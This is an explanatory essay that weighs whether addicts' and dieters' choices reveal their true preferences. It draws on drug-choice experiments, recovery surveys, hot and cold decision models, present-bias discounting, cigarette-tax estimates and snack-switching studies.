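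Caplan suspects that addicts' regrets are largely a way to escape blame, and he points to heavy users who have no wish to change. For them, "extreme preference" may well be the right description. But he allows that theories of divided or short-sighted selves might fit a moderate user who "wants to quit", and many smokers fit that description.

### Cocaine or five dollars

Laboratories have tested whether drug users will turn down a dose for a small sum of money. In *Alternative reinforcers differentially modify cocaine self-administration by humans* (Hart et al., 2000), Carl Hart, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, and his colleagues studied six experienced crack cocaine smokers, two men and four women, who stayed in hospital for the experiment. At the start of a session, each participant smoked a sample of that day's dose. They then had five chances to choose between the same dose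 again and $5, given as cash on some days and as a merchandise voucher on others.

The participants tended to choose cocaine when the dose was large and to pass it up when the dose was small. They chose less of it when the alternative was cash than when it was vouchers. According to a 2013 *New York Times* profile of Hart, every participant took the money when he raised the sum to $20. Kirkpatrick et al. (2012) used the same two sums in a similar experiment with methamphetamine and a related stimulant. They expected participants to choose less of the drug when offered the larger sum, as earlier work with animals and people had suggested.

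Small amounts of money can affect whether people choose cocaine. In *Effect of experimental analogs of contingency management treatment on cocaine seeking behavior*, 15 cocaine-dependent people worked for small units of cocaine or for money over ten sessions, with each further unit requiring more work than the last. They chose cocaine significantly less often when the alternative was $3 than when it was $1. In other experiments, a better alternative had little effect on cocaine users' choices unless cocaine also became more expensive.

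These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a taste of crack removes all control. They are weaker evidence about what the participants wanted from life, because the doses were modest, the hospital was free of dealers and friends who used, and a person who takes $5 may intend to spend it on crack next week. Clinics generally prefer vouchers to cash because vouchers are harder to convert into crack. However, Festinger, Dugosh and colleagues note evidence in *Contingency management for cocaine treatment* that cash may work better.

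Researchers have also paid people to abstain in ordinary life. In a 1994 trial, Stephen Higgins and colleagues randomly assigned 40 cocaine-dependent outpatients to counselling alone or with vouchers for each cocaine-free urine sample. Over 24 weeks, the longest stretch of abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks with vouchers and 6.0 without. Kevin Volpp and colleagues (2009) tested payments for quitting smoking among 878 employees of a large American company. All received information about quitting programmes, and half could also earn up to $750, most of it for quitting and not relapsing. Nine or twelve months after joining, chemical tests confirmed that 14.7% of those offered money had quit, compared with 5.0% of the others. Six months later, after the payments had ended, the figures were 9.4% and 3.6%.

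About 10% of the smokers offered money in Volpp's trial stopped because of it, so they were evidently able to stop. More than 80% had the same offer and went on smoking. The trial doesn't show whether they were unable to stop or whether $750 wasn't enough.

It is also odd that $750 would persuade anyone to quit. Quitting would save a pack-a-day smoker several times that much within a year or so and improve her health for decades. A rational addict of the kind Becker and Murphy described might have been so close to quitting that a little extra money was enough. Or the payment may have persuaded her because it was near and certain, when larger but more distant gains had not. In that case, her earlier smoking is poor evidence that she valued cigarettes more than all those gains.

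### How many people stop

In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), the psychologist Gene Heyman relies more on surveys of the general population than on laboratory studies. The surveys show that roughly 60 to 80% of people who were once addicted to drugs no longer are, and that they usually recover by their thirties, often without treatment. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated from a large American survey that half of people dependent on cocaine recover within about five years of becoming dependent. The equivalent figure was six years for cannabis, 14 for alcohol and 26 for nicotine. They estimated the lifetime chance of recovery at 99% for cocaine and 84% for nicotine.

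This is consistent with the high failure rate of attempts to quit. About three quarters of people who stop smoking relapse within a year, but a smoker who makes one attempt a year, with a one in ten chance of success each time, has an 88% chance of having quit after twenty years (1 − 0.9²⁰). Doctors see many failed attempts, and patients in treatment tend to have more stubborn problems. Population surveys include people who eventually succeeded, but they miss those whose addiction killed them and often those who are homeless or in prison.

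Heyman argues that addiction is a disorder of choice because most people with it eventually quit, and do so for reasons such as a child, a job or the cost of the habit. These reasons support his case more than the recovery rate does, since most children eventually stop wetting the bed and nobody concludes that they had been choosing to do it. If people quit because their circumstances gave them better reasons to, their drug use was at least open to reasons at that point, though it may have been less so five years earlier.

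The sociologist Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had been addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam and found that few relapsed after they came home. In Heyman's view, this was because they had better things to do and more to lose. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that the veterans encountered fewer sights and situations they associated with the drug. Coming home changed both the soldiers' alternatives and their surroundings, so their recovery supports both explanations.

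### Brain disease, choice and Pickard's view

The main opposing view is that addiction is a disease of the brain. Alan Leshner, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, wrote its best-known statement in 1997. He said that people start taking drugs voluntarily, but that prolonged use throws a "metaphorical switch" in the brain, after which they seek drugs compulsively. If he is right about the compulsion, a dependent smoker's purchases do not reveal her preferences. He also hoped the disease view would reduce stigma and attract money for treatment.

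Brain changes do not by themselves show that addictive use is compulsive. Every lasting habit or skill alters the brain, and Caplan asks whether we would diagnose nuns as ill if their brain chemistry differed from other people's. The choice and disease views may not conflict. Hofmeyr (2015), in *The Economics of Addiction*, reports an argument by Ross, Sharp and colleagues that the two views describe addiction at different levels, so one could study both a person's pattern of choices and the neural processes behind it. The views are compatible as long as the disease theorist claims only that something has gone wrong in the brain. The behavior of Hart's participants is evidence against the further claim that the user cannot do otherwise.

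Hanna Pickard, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University who has also worked in a clinic, criticises the brain-disease view in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage With Nothing but Cocaine* (2026). She asks why anyone would keep using drugs when the harm is evident and severe. Her title refers to experiments in which rats with unlimited cocaine and little else to do pressed a lever for it until they died. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, 24 rats had learned to prefer a lever that delivered cocaine to one that delivered nothing. When the other lever began to deliver water sweetened with saccharin, they quickly switched to it. But rats do not always choose the sweet option. *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* describes how experimenters can turn them back towards the drug by changing the drug's dose, the effort needed to get the alternative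 or the delay before the alternative arrives.

Pickard concludes that drug use in addiction is voluntary. In *Addiction with Hanna Pickard*, an interview on the Overthink podcast, she explains that she means it is flexible and directed at a goal, unlike a habit that a stimulus triggers automatically. She began to doubt the disease view when she saw patients stop using with the help of a contract that they and their therapy group had signed. She argues that addiction has many causes, and that the brain-disease view obscures those other than brain pathology, such as self-medication, self-harm and denial. She does not deny that brain pathology drives some addicts' use.

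The evidence largely supports Pickard in this sense of "voluntary". *Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine* observes that addicted people will not work or pay for cocaine when they expect less from it, which is a sign of goal-directed action. But a very strong desire would also produce flexible, goal-directed behaviour, as when a smoker finds the corner shop shut at midnight and drives to a petrol station. So Pickard's evidence rules out the idea that addicts act automatically once the drug is in front of them, but it doesn't show whether they rank the drug above what they give up for it.

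Pickard has more to offer on that question when she discusses what addicts value. She describes an informal study in which the psychologist Robert West asked people who had stopped smoking that week whether they thought of themselves as smokers or ex-smokers. Half said ex-smokers. Six months later, half of those were still abstinent, while everyone who had said "smoker" was smoking again. The people who called themselves ex-smokers may simply have known that they had a better chance. Pickard thinks that the label itself helps, because people try to live up to the standards of a group they value belonging to. She suggests that the same process can keep addicts using, since someone whose sense of self rests mostly on being an addict would lose that too by giving up the drug.

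In the interview, Pickard reads out the words of Jake, a patient of the physician Gabor Maté. "Yeah, the coke's my life," he says, and he cares more about it than about his loved ones. She does not think Jake is in denial. In her view, he knows what he values, but his values have adapted to years of addiction and are bad for him. He acts as he says he prefers, so there is no gap between his preferences and his behaviour. If Pickard is right, an addict can choose the drug, prefer it on reflection, and still be worse off for getting it.

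### "Wanting" without liking

Unlike Jake, many addicts keep taking a drug they no longer much enjoy. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explain this by separating two processes that normally go together. One, which they call "wanting", makes a reward and its cues attractive and produces the urge to go after the reward. The other, "liking", is the pleasure of having it. They use quotation marks because "wanting" in their sense is an urge that a cue such as an ashtray can trigger, not a preference.

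The experiments mostly used rats, which lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape at unpleasant tastes. Experimenters use these expressions to measure liking, then interfere with a brain system that uses the chemical messenger dopamine. According to Bernheim and Rangel's summary, neither stimulating nor suppressing this system changed the rats' expressions, and even massive damage to it left liking intact. But when experimenters injected a little amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, a region that dopamine neurons supply, the rats sought the reward harder and did not appear to enjoy it more. There is also some evidence that drugs that block dopamine do not reduce the pleasure people report from amphetamine and nicotine.

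Other experiments suggest that the dopamine system instead learns to predict rewards. When monkeys receive juice a few seconds after a signal, their dopamine neurons at first respond to the juice. After some repetitions they respond to the signal, and the response is stronger when the expected reward is bigger. Bernheim and Rangel read this as a forecast of pleasure that the brain learns from experience. Most foods affect the forecast only through the pleasure they give. Addictive drugs also act on the dopamine system directly, so the forecast rises well above the pleasure the drug gives. On this account, someone who has smoked for twenty years feels drawn to each cigarette as though it would be much more pleasant than it is.

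In this sense, she might buy cigarettes without preferring them, even if her desire for them is not irresistible. She can still override the urge by thinking about something else or about the consequences, as even severely addicted people sometimes do for long periods. But pursuing something without pleasure is not always a mistake. A mountaineer may be miserable for most of a climb and still be right to say that she wanted to do it. The cigarette counts as a mistake only if the smoker was seeking pleasure, or some other benefit, that it failed to provide.

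### Drugs that reduce craving

If craving can pull a person away from what she prefers, removing it should help her act on that preference. Researchers have begun to test this with GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which imitate a gut hormone and which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity. NIH's *GLP-1 plus therapy can reduce heavy drinking* describes a Danish trial, published in May 2026, in 108 people with obesity who were seeking treatment for alcohol use disorder. They received weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for 26 weeks and were offered talking therapy, and 88 completed the trial. The share of days on which they drank heavily fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with the placebo, according to MIMS's *Semaglutide may be beneficial to individuals with alcohol use disorder, obesity*. The drug's estimated effect was 13.7 points, or about four days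 a month. People on semaglutide also reported a larger fall in craving.

Smaller trials have had more mixed results. Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave 48 drinkers low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide craved alcohol less and drank less on drinking days, but they did not drink on fewer days. Among the few participants who also smoked, those on semaglutide cut down more on cigarettes. This is promising for nicotine, but it rests on about a dozen people. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) reports on a trial of a tablet form in 50 adults. Heavy drinking days fell, but the tablet did not significantly reduce participants' craving when they were exposed to alcohol cues. If that result holds up, the drug may change drinking by some means other than weakening the response to cues.

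If a drug did remove a woman's craving for cigarettes and she then stopped smoking, that would show that the craving had kept her smoking, but not that she had preferred not to smoke. A pill that removed a pianist's urge to play would probably stop her playing, and nobody would conclude that she had never wanted to play. Semaglutide also reduces appetite, so the man at the lunch counter might take it and pass up the cake. Perhaps he had wanted the salad all along and the drug made it easier to choose, or perhaps he used to want cake and now doesn't. Caplan makes a related point when he asks whether alcohol's ability to make people less shy is evidence that shyness is a disease.

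Her decision to take the drug is better evidence of what she wants. If she asks for it knowing what it will do, keeps taking it when she could stop, and is glad of the result, she has acted repeatedly on a wish to be without the craving. The people in the Danish trial had all come for treatment, so they probably already had some such wish. The trial gives no evidence about drinkers who would refuse the injection because they like wanting a drink.

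### Hot and cold states

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) built an economic model on the idea of a distorted forecast. They assume that addicts often use by mistake, that past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger these mistakes, and that they know this and try to manage it.

The person in the model is always in one of two modes. In the cold mode she picks the option she most prefers, taking account of how she is likely to behave later. In the hot mode she uses the drug regardless of her preferences. She can't choose her mode directly, but she can affect the odds. At the start of each period she decides whether to go out, stay at home or enter rehabilitation. She will meet fewer cues at home than if she goes out, while rehabilitation is unpleasant but guarantees that she abstains for a while. The more she has used in the past, the more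 likely a cue is to tip her into the hot mode. In the simulations that Bernheim and Rangel published a year later, the weekly chance of cue-triggered use is at most 25% for a drug resembling cigarettes and 80% for one resembling heroin, and staying at home halves it.

The person in this model uses on purpose in some weeks and by mistake in others. She may go to a party meaning to smoke, which is a sound choice in the model. She may also stay at home meaning not to smoke, smell a neighbour's cigarette, and smoke anyway. The model thus explains why people pay to make their own drug use harder or less pleasant, which Becker and Murphy's theory handled badly. A recovering alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes him ill if he drinks, because he expects to enter a hot mode and wants to limit what he does in it.

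The model also helps explain why some heavy users stop trying to abstain. Avoiding cues is worth the trouble only if it is likely enough to work, and past use makes success less likely. At the highest levels of addiction, the simulated heroin users mostly resign themselves to using. A person who calmly and deliberately decides to use may therefore still prefer to abstain.

The model is less good at explaining why so many addicts eventually recover. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* points out that the model does not explicitly consider recovery without treatment, and adds a process in which, as addicts age, drug use becomes less rewarding and their control over the urge improves.

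The most important premise for inferring preferences from choices is that only cold choices count as evidence. Bernheim and Rangel insist that the person has one set of preferences in both modes, rather than two selves with rival preferences, and that in the hot mode she fails to act on them. An observer who accepts this still has to tell the modes apart, and he can't do it by watching her smoke, because a planned cigarette looks the same as a triggered one. He could ask what set off the choice. If the sister passed a group of smokers outside her office on Tuesday and messaged her brother a minute later, a cue is a likely explanation, though less likely if she had thought about it all afternoon. But if he counts a choice as hot merely because it conflicts with what she said on Sunday, he is assuming what he wanted to find out.

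Cues also prompt actions that hardly anyone would call mistakes. *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior*, which develops a rival model in which the hot and cold selves each have preferences, gives the example of a picture of a starving child that arouses the desire to donate. If only cold choices count, a man who gives $50 because he saw the picture has acted against his preferences. It seems at least as plausible that the picture reminded him of something he cares about. Bernheim and Rangel can reply that a cued action is a mistake only when the forecast behind it is false, and that the photograph does not disrupt his dopamine system as nicotine does. That is a fair answer, but it means that the action is a mistake because of the false forecast, not because he was in a hot state. It also makes their argument much weaker for the man at the lunch counter, unless cake distorts the forecast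 too, which scientists still dispute.

Cool judgement can be mistaken too. A man may decide at noon to walk the five miles home, then take the bus at six because his feet hurt, which he had failed to allow for. A smoker who plans on Sunday morning, just after a cigarette, to quit may underestimate how bad Tuesday will be. Her suffering on Tuesday is real, and her plan should have taken it into account.

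Jake's case raises the opposite problem. He describes his life with cocaine calmly, and nothing he says suggests that a cue prompted his words. If he chooses cocaine in that state because he values it above everything else, then on Bernheim and Rangel's premise his choice reveals his preference and counts in full. Pickard would still try to talk him out of it, and she would have to argue about what is good for him, since he has already told her what he wants.

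## Preferences that reverse as the moment approaches

Bernheim and Rangel's addict wants the same thing all week and sometimes fails to act on it. Many economists instead assume that what she wants depends on how soon she could smoke. They call a person present-biased if she gives extra weight to the present, so that her preferences reverse as a temptation approaches. Such a smoker prefers on Sunday not to smoke on Thursday, but when Thursday comes she would rather smoke. This can happen even if she has learned nothing new in between and isn't in any unusual state.

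### Three ways of discounting

Most people care less about a pleasure or a harm the longer they have to wait for it. Becker and Murphy's smoker discounts exponentially, which means that each further day of delay takes away the same proportion of the value. Write δ for the proportion left after one day. (Becker and Murphy use the letter for something else, the share of the stock that fades.) Her total is then

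U₀ + δU₁ + δ²U₂ + …

where U₀ is how well off she is today, U₁ is how well off she will be tomorrow, and so on.

A cigarette might give her a pleasure of 5 when she smokes it and do her a harm of 8 three days later. With δ at 0.9, the harm counts as 8 × 0.9³, or 5.83, so at the moment of smoking the cigarette is worth −0.83 to her. Ten days earlier, she would have multiplied both numbers by a further 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, making the cigarette worth −0.29. The extra delay shrinks the pleasure and the harm by the same proportion, so the sign never changes. With δ at 0.8, she is very impatient and the cigarette is worth +0.90 when she smokes it. She approves of smoking it however far ahead she considers it, so her plans and her behaviour still agree.

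Under hyperbolic discounting, which the psychologist George Ainslie did much to develop, the first days of delay reduce an outcome's value far more than later days do. A common formula divides each value by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, and a cigarette gives pleasure worth 5 when smoked and harm worth 8 three days later. At the moment of smoking, the cigarette is worth 5 − 8/4, or +3. Ten days before, it is worth 5/11 − 8/14, or about −0.12.

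Economists mostly use a simpler formula with the same effect, called quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised it in 1968, and David Laibson made it popular in the 1990s:

U₀ + β(δU₁ + δ²U₂ + …)

A person who discounts like this multiplies the value of everything in the future by the same factor, β, on top of ordinary exponential discounting. If β is 1, she is the planner in Becker and Murphy's model, but if β is below 1, she can make a plan and later prefer to break it.

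Experiments that compare smokers with non-smokers often fail to separate the two kinds of impatience. Hofmeyr confirms the usual finding that smokers discount the future more heavily, though he disputes that hyperbolic discounting best describes people's choices. But smokers may discount more heavily only because they have a lower δ, and a smoker with only a low δ would be content to keep smoking. Hofmeyr points out that experimenters have to offer some rewards with no delay to measure β separately.

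### Thursday's cigarette

Now let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, and let the harm of 8 come in old age. On Sunday, both the pleasure and the harm of Thursday's cigarette lie ahead, so the smoker halves both. The cigarette is worth 0.5 × (5 − 8), or −1.5, and she would rather not have it. On Thursday the pleasure is immediate, so she halves only the harm. The cigarette is now worth 5 − 4, or +1, and she smokes it. By bedtime only the harm is left, which she counts as −4.

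If she is naive, meaning that she does not foresee her own reversals, she expects on Sunday to refuse Thursday's cigarette, and on Thursday she expects to refuse Friday's. She can smoke every day for years while sincerely predicting that she is about to stop. If she is sophisticated, meaning that she does foresee them, she knows on Sunday that she will smoke on Thursday. Foresight alone doesn't stop her, because the cigarette is still worth +1 to her when it comes, but it does give her a reason on Sunday to put the cigarette out of reach, even if she has to give something up to do so.

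Foresight makes more difference when the smoker can choose which day to quit. Suppose that quitting takes one bad day, with a harm of 6, and that each day of delay adds 4 to the harm she will suffer in old age. Her β is one half, so she gives future harm half weight. Quitting today counts as 6 and quitting tomorrow counts as 5 (half of 6 plus half of 4), so tomorrow looks better. The naive smoker waits, makes the same calculation the next day, and never quits. The sophisticated smoker predicts what she will do tomorrow. If she would put it off again, waiting today means a delay of at least two days, which counts as at least 7 (half of 6 plus half of 8), so she quits today. If she can count on herself to quit tomorrow, she waits until then. In both cases she quits by tomorrow, even though her β is the same as the naive smoker's.

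Foresight can discourage people too. A smoker who is sure she will relapse on Saturday whatever she does has little reason to put up with withdrawal on Thursday and Friday.

Some evidence suggests that many smokers are naive. American high-school seniors who smoked were too optimistic about quitting. Gruber and Kőszegi cite figures showing that, among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 72% of those who expected to be smoking five years later were doing so, compared with 74% of those who expected not to be. They also quote an estimate that the average American smoker in 1993 tried to quit every eight and a half months, and that 54% of serious attempts failed within a week. A planner trying one method after another might also fail often, but Gruber and Kőszegi find it implausible that smokers would learn so slowly.

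### Present bias in the rational addiction model

Gruber and Kőszegi kept most of Becker and Murphy's model, including the stock of past smoking, but replaced exponential discounting with beta-delta discounting. A sophisticated smoker can't settle today what she will do next month, so they treated her as playing a game against her later selves, in which she chooses the best plan that she will actually carry out.

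Present bias makes a person easier to hook. As before, let m be the amount by which an extra unit of stock raises the value of another cigarette, and k how steeply the harm mounts. Let f be the share of the stock that fades in each period. Past smoking then leads to more smoking if

m > βk × δ(1 − f)² / (1 − δ(1 − f)²)

When f = 0.5 and δ = 1, the fraction on the right is one third. So m must exceed k/3 for someone with β = 1, but only k/6 for someone with the same tastes and β = 0.5.

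This smoker gives the future half weight but doesn't ignore it, so she too cuts down when she hears that the tax will rise. The mothers who smoked less before an announced tax rise could therefore have been either consistent planners or present-biased smokers. In principle, the two models differ in how strongly people respond to a tax rise one month away compared with one three months away. Gruber and Kőszegi had too little data to test for this difference, since even with all the months pooled, their estimate was only 2.3 times its standard error.

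The two models imply very different cigarette taxes. If smokers are consistent planners, the government has reason to tax cigarettes only for the harm smokers do to other people. If smokers are present-biased, it also has reason to tax cigarettes for the part of the harm they do themselves that they would have avoided by keeping to their plans. Economists call this harm to themselves an internality. Gruber and Kőszegi valued a year at the end of a smoker's life at $99,110 and assumed that smokers die 6.1 years early on average. These figures put the value of the life lost per pack at $30.45, about a hundred times the usual estimates of the harm to others.

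They assumed a modest present bias, with β at 0.9 over a month. A smoker with this bias already takes account of nine tenths of the $30.45, so she neglects about $3. The best tax is lower than that, because a sophisticated smoker also smokes less today to influence what she does later. Their estimates ranged from $0.33 to $2.89 a pack, depending on how fast the stock fades and how strongly past smoking drives present smoking. They set the lowest figure aside because smoking had settled too quickly after past tax rises to fit it, and concluded that the tax for self-inflicted harm should be at least about a dollar. American cigarette taxes averaged 65 cents at the time.

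The tax would be higher for naive smokers. A naive smoker may say that this one cigarette does no harm, and she would be right if she then stopped, as she plans to. The tax has to correct her false forecast as well as her lack of self-control. Gruber and Kőszegi show that a tax high enough to rule out all harmful smoking could be justified for naive smokers but never for sophisticated ones.

Gruber and Kőszegi assumed the value of β rather than estimating it, so their dollar figure only illustrates what present bias would imply. They counted early death but not illness, which makes the figure too low if the rest is right. They also had to decide how long "now" lasts. If the period is a month, a woman who resolves at breakfast not to smoke that evening and then smokes hasn't reversed her preference in the model, because breakfast and evening both fall within the present. The model can represent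 her reversal only if the period is a few hours long, and the right β for a period that short might be quite different.

### Snacks and groceries

Food is easier to study than cigarettes, since experimenters can hand it out in workplaces. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other organisations in Amsterdam. Each person chose between fruit (apples or bananas) and something less healthy (Mars bars, Snickers, crisps or coated nuts), to be eaten a week later at a stated time of day. When the experimenters came back, they let everyone choose again as if for the first time.

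Of the 200 people, 99 had ordered fruit, but on the day only about one in six of the 200 took it. Roughly 70 of the 99 switched to an unhealthy snack, while about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. Some people felt they ought to take what they had ordered, and the experimenters assured them that they could have anything, which may have led a few of them to switch.

Read and van Leeuwen also varied hunger. They approached people either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and promised delivery at one of those times. This let them separate present bias from another explanation, that people who have just eaten can't imagine being hungry. Some people were hungry both when they chose and at delivery, and others had just eaten both times, so these two groups didn't have to imagine a different level of hunger. Among those who had ordered fruit, nine of the 11 in the first group and 62%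 of the 37 in the second still switched. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after a "last cigarette". Such smokers know how strong the desire is because they are feeling it, but they ask their future selves for self-control that they don't ask of themselves today.

The same pattern fits a man who plans to eat salad but eats cake. To adapt one of their examples, suppose the salad gives him 25 at lunch and 200 later, and the cake gives him 100 at lunch and 100 later. With β at 0.5, he values the salad at 112.5 and the cake at 100 from a distance, but at the counter he values the salad at 125 and the cake at 150.

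*Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2020) reports a larger test with 389 customers of grocery shops in poor districts of Chicago and Los Angeles. The customers did not know they were in an experiment. Each filled a $10 basket for free delivery a week later, choosing from 20 foods, half of them fruit and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks. At the door, the delivery person unexpectedly offered to exchange up to four items.

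At the first delivery, 38% of the customers in Chicago and 39% in Los Angeles exchanged something. Of the baskets whose balance changed, 86% ended up with a smaller share of fruit and vegetables. The average effect was small because most people changed little or nothing. Out of ten items, the average basket lost about a fifth of one fruit or vegetable item, and it gained about 60 calories on a total of around 3,000. When the shop offered customers the choice to give up further exchanges, those who had made exchanges were less likely to accept, which suggests that many did not see themselves as having a problem.

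In Chicago, all the fruit and vegetables were perishable and none of the snacks were, so some people might have refused fruit because it was bruised. Sadoff and colleagues therefore stocked mostly perishable foods of both kinds in Los Angeles, including bread and pastries from the bakery. Reversals were about as common there as in Chicago.

More recent results are mixed. *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* reports an experiment with 697 low-income high-school students in China, who showed strong present bias for food and also for money, where several other studies had found none. In an earlier version by Cheung and co-authors (2020), when students decided on the day itself rather than in advance, they took 4.2% more food and 7% more money on the earlier date. But *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (Danzer and Zeidler, 2024) found no inconsistency across 3,666 choices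 of college canteen lunches that participants then ate. People may be less tempted by a whole lunch than by a chocolate bar in the late afternoon.

Certainty may also play a part. In *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025), workers divided 30 to 50 minutes of tedious tasks between two weeks, deciding either two days ahead or when the work was about to start. They were far more present-biased when the consequences of their decision were certain. If that holds for cigarettes, it would make them unusually tempting, since a smoker can be sure of the relief but may never get the disease.

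### Did they just change their minds?

People's tastes vary from day to day, so a customer who swaps carrots for crisps may just have had carrots for lunch. They may also have learned something during the week that they could not have allowed for. *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, briefly gives the usual answer, which is that such changes should be random and so cancel out. The notes describe an experiment in which 60% of thirsty people chose a drink of juice now over twice as much in five minutes. When both options were 20 minutes further off, only 30% chose the smaller drink. It is hard to see why changes in taste would consistently favour the smaller drink when it was available immediately.

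But new information can produce one-way switching in people whose preferences are consistent. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 70% chance that on delivery day she will like crisps better than an apple by 3 points, and a 30% chance that her stomach will be upset and she will like the apple better by 10. The apple is the better order in advance, because 0.3 × 10 is more than 0.7 × 3. If a thousand such customers order apples, about 700 will ask for crisps at the door because their stomachs turn out to be fine, not because they were tempted.

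Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, study pairs of choices between which people may receive new information. They prove that, for a broad class of preferences, such choices are inconsistent with a stable plan only when the later ranking of some pair of options is *always* the reverse of the earlier one. This rarely happens. In Amsterdam, the ranking did not always reverse, since about three in ten of those who had ordered fruit still took it.

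So switching rates alone can't rule out the innocent explanation, however lopsided they are. Strack and Taubinsky show that an experimenter can do better by measuring how much people would pay for one option over the other. In the example, the customer would pay up to 0.9 in advance for the apple over the crisps (3 minus 2.1). On the day, she would pay 10 for the apple in some cases and 3 for the crisps in others, which still averages 0.9 in favour of the apple. If customers are present-biased, the average moves towards the crisps.

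The innocent explanation is hard to accept for snacks. The three in ten who kept their fruit would have to care about it much more than the seven in ten cared about their chocolate, and office workers rarely learn anything that important about a snack in a week. The explanation is more plausible for smoking, because a smoker who plans to quit on Monday may find out that day that her mother is ill. But if the same plan fails every month for ten years, she should have learned to expect that something will come up.

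The juice experiment is also limited because it compares choices about near and distant drinks, and doesn't show whether people abandon a plan as the time approaches. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) designed experiments to distinguish these two patterns, using smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, and found that at least half of the participants were consistent over time. Together, the evidence makes it likely that many people are present-biased about food and drink, but far from certain that any particular smoker is.

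### Whose ranking counts?

Suppose that she is, and that the numbers for Thursday's cigarette are correct. On Sunday she ranks abstaining above smoking, and on Thursday she reverses the ranking. Gruber and Kőszegi judge by her long-run preferences, the ones she has before the cigarette is at hand. They note that she would use these herself if she were voting today on a tax that started tomorrow. Sadoff and colleagues reply that favouring the long-run ranking is "simply tradition". There are reasons for the tradition, but some are weaker than they look.

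One is that her Sunday self is far enough from the temptation to judge impartially. But she can be far from one cigarette and still not be calm. Read and van Leeuwen found that people's hunger while ordering a snack affected their choice, even when the snack was for just after lunch, when they would be full. They chose an unhealthy snack 44% of the time if they were hungry while ordering and 26% if they had just eaten.

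Another reason to side with her preference against smoking is that she holds it on most days. She is against Thursday's cigarette from Sunday to Wednesday and again on Friday, and wants it only on Thursday. But on those other days, the person who would go without is, in effect, someone else, her Thursday self. Anyone can order fruit for next week without giving up anything today. Similarly, a manager can be calm and consistent about scheduling overtime for his staff, but that doesn't settle whether the overtime is worth doing.

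Regret at bedtime is even weaker evidence. By then the pleasure is past and the harm is still to come, so anyone who looks only forward will wish she hadn't smoked. Even Becker and Murphy's planner, with a pleasure of 10 and a harm of 8, would wish this if she looked only forward. Regret counts for more if the smoker gives the remembered pleasure its full weight and still thinks the cigarette wasn't worth it.

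The best argument for the long-run view is that her Sunday ranking is fairer, unless a harm matters less because it comes later. On Sunday she halves both the pleasure and the harm, so their ratio stays 5 to 8, as it would for a friend who cared equally about every part of her life. On Thursday she counts the pleasure in full but halves the harm, from 8 to 4, merely because it comes later.

This works only if Sunday's figures are right, and calm people can underestimate a later craving. If Thursday's relief is worth 9 rather than the 5 she expected, the cigarette is worth having even if she counts the harm in full. An observer couldn't tell her bad forecast from present bias. Such mistakes are common. In an experiment that Read and van Leeuwen describe, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who decided before seeing the questions were much more likely to take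 the chocolate, apparently because they didn't foresee how curious they would become. In another, people who had not yet held a hand in ice water greatly underestimated the pain. A smoker who has been through withdrawal several times ought to forecast it better, though people may also remember pain poorly.

A different approach is to count a change as an improvement only if she would accept it at every moment, which avoids choosing between her Sunday and Thursday preferences. A ban on smoking this Thursday alone fails this test, because on Thursday she loses 1 by it. But a ban covering both Thursday and Friday passes, if she would otherwise smoke on both days. On Thursday she loses 1 from her own cigarette and gains 1.5 from Friday's, which she doesn't want herself to have. On Friday she loses 1 and gains 4, because she is spared the harm of Thursday's. She comes out ahead on both days, and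 on every other day too. Gruber and Kőszegi prove something similar for a small permanent tax. She loses almost nothing by smoking very slightly less today, because the last puff was barely worth it, while the cut in her later smoking is a real gain by today's standards.

If she is naive, she believes on Thursday that she will refuse Friday's cigarette even without a ban. The ban therefore seems to make her worse off by 1 and achieve nothing, so she votes against it. By her own values this is a mistake, because without the ban she will smoke. A rule that requires her agreement at every moment would respect her vote, whereas a rule that requires only that she be better off by the values she holds at each moment would override it. Whoever applies the second rule needs to know better than she does what she will do on Friday.

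Agreement among a smoker's temporal selves also doesn't determine how large the tax should be. Every self gains from a tax of a few cents, but they disagree about a tax of a dollar, so Gruber and Kőszegi needed the long-run ranking to get their figure. As a compromise, Gruber and Kőszegi mention respecting the smoker's present bias on the day the tax begins and correcting it only afterwards. This would lower the tax, though not by much unless β is close to zero or δ is well below one.

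In later work, Bernheim and Rangel proposed ranking goods using only the comparisons that a person never reverses. Suppose a customer who can have two items orders apples and carrots, but when they are delivered she keeps the apples and swaps the carrots for crisps. She passes over cake both times. The method ranks apples above cake for her, but it leaves carrots and crisps unranked, even though that is the comparison of interest.

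Sadoff and colleagues used the choices each customer never changed to estimate how much she valued fruit, fat, protein and so on, then judged the exchanges by those values. If she consistently chose fruit over snacks, they counted a swap of fruit for crisps as a loss. By this measure, half of the inconsistent baskets were worse after the exchange, which falls well short of showing that changing one's mind at the door is generally a mistake. They assumed, though, that she values the same things in the foods she switched as in the others. Someone who always chooses bananas over cake may still have a real and reasonable liking for crisps.

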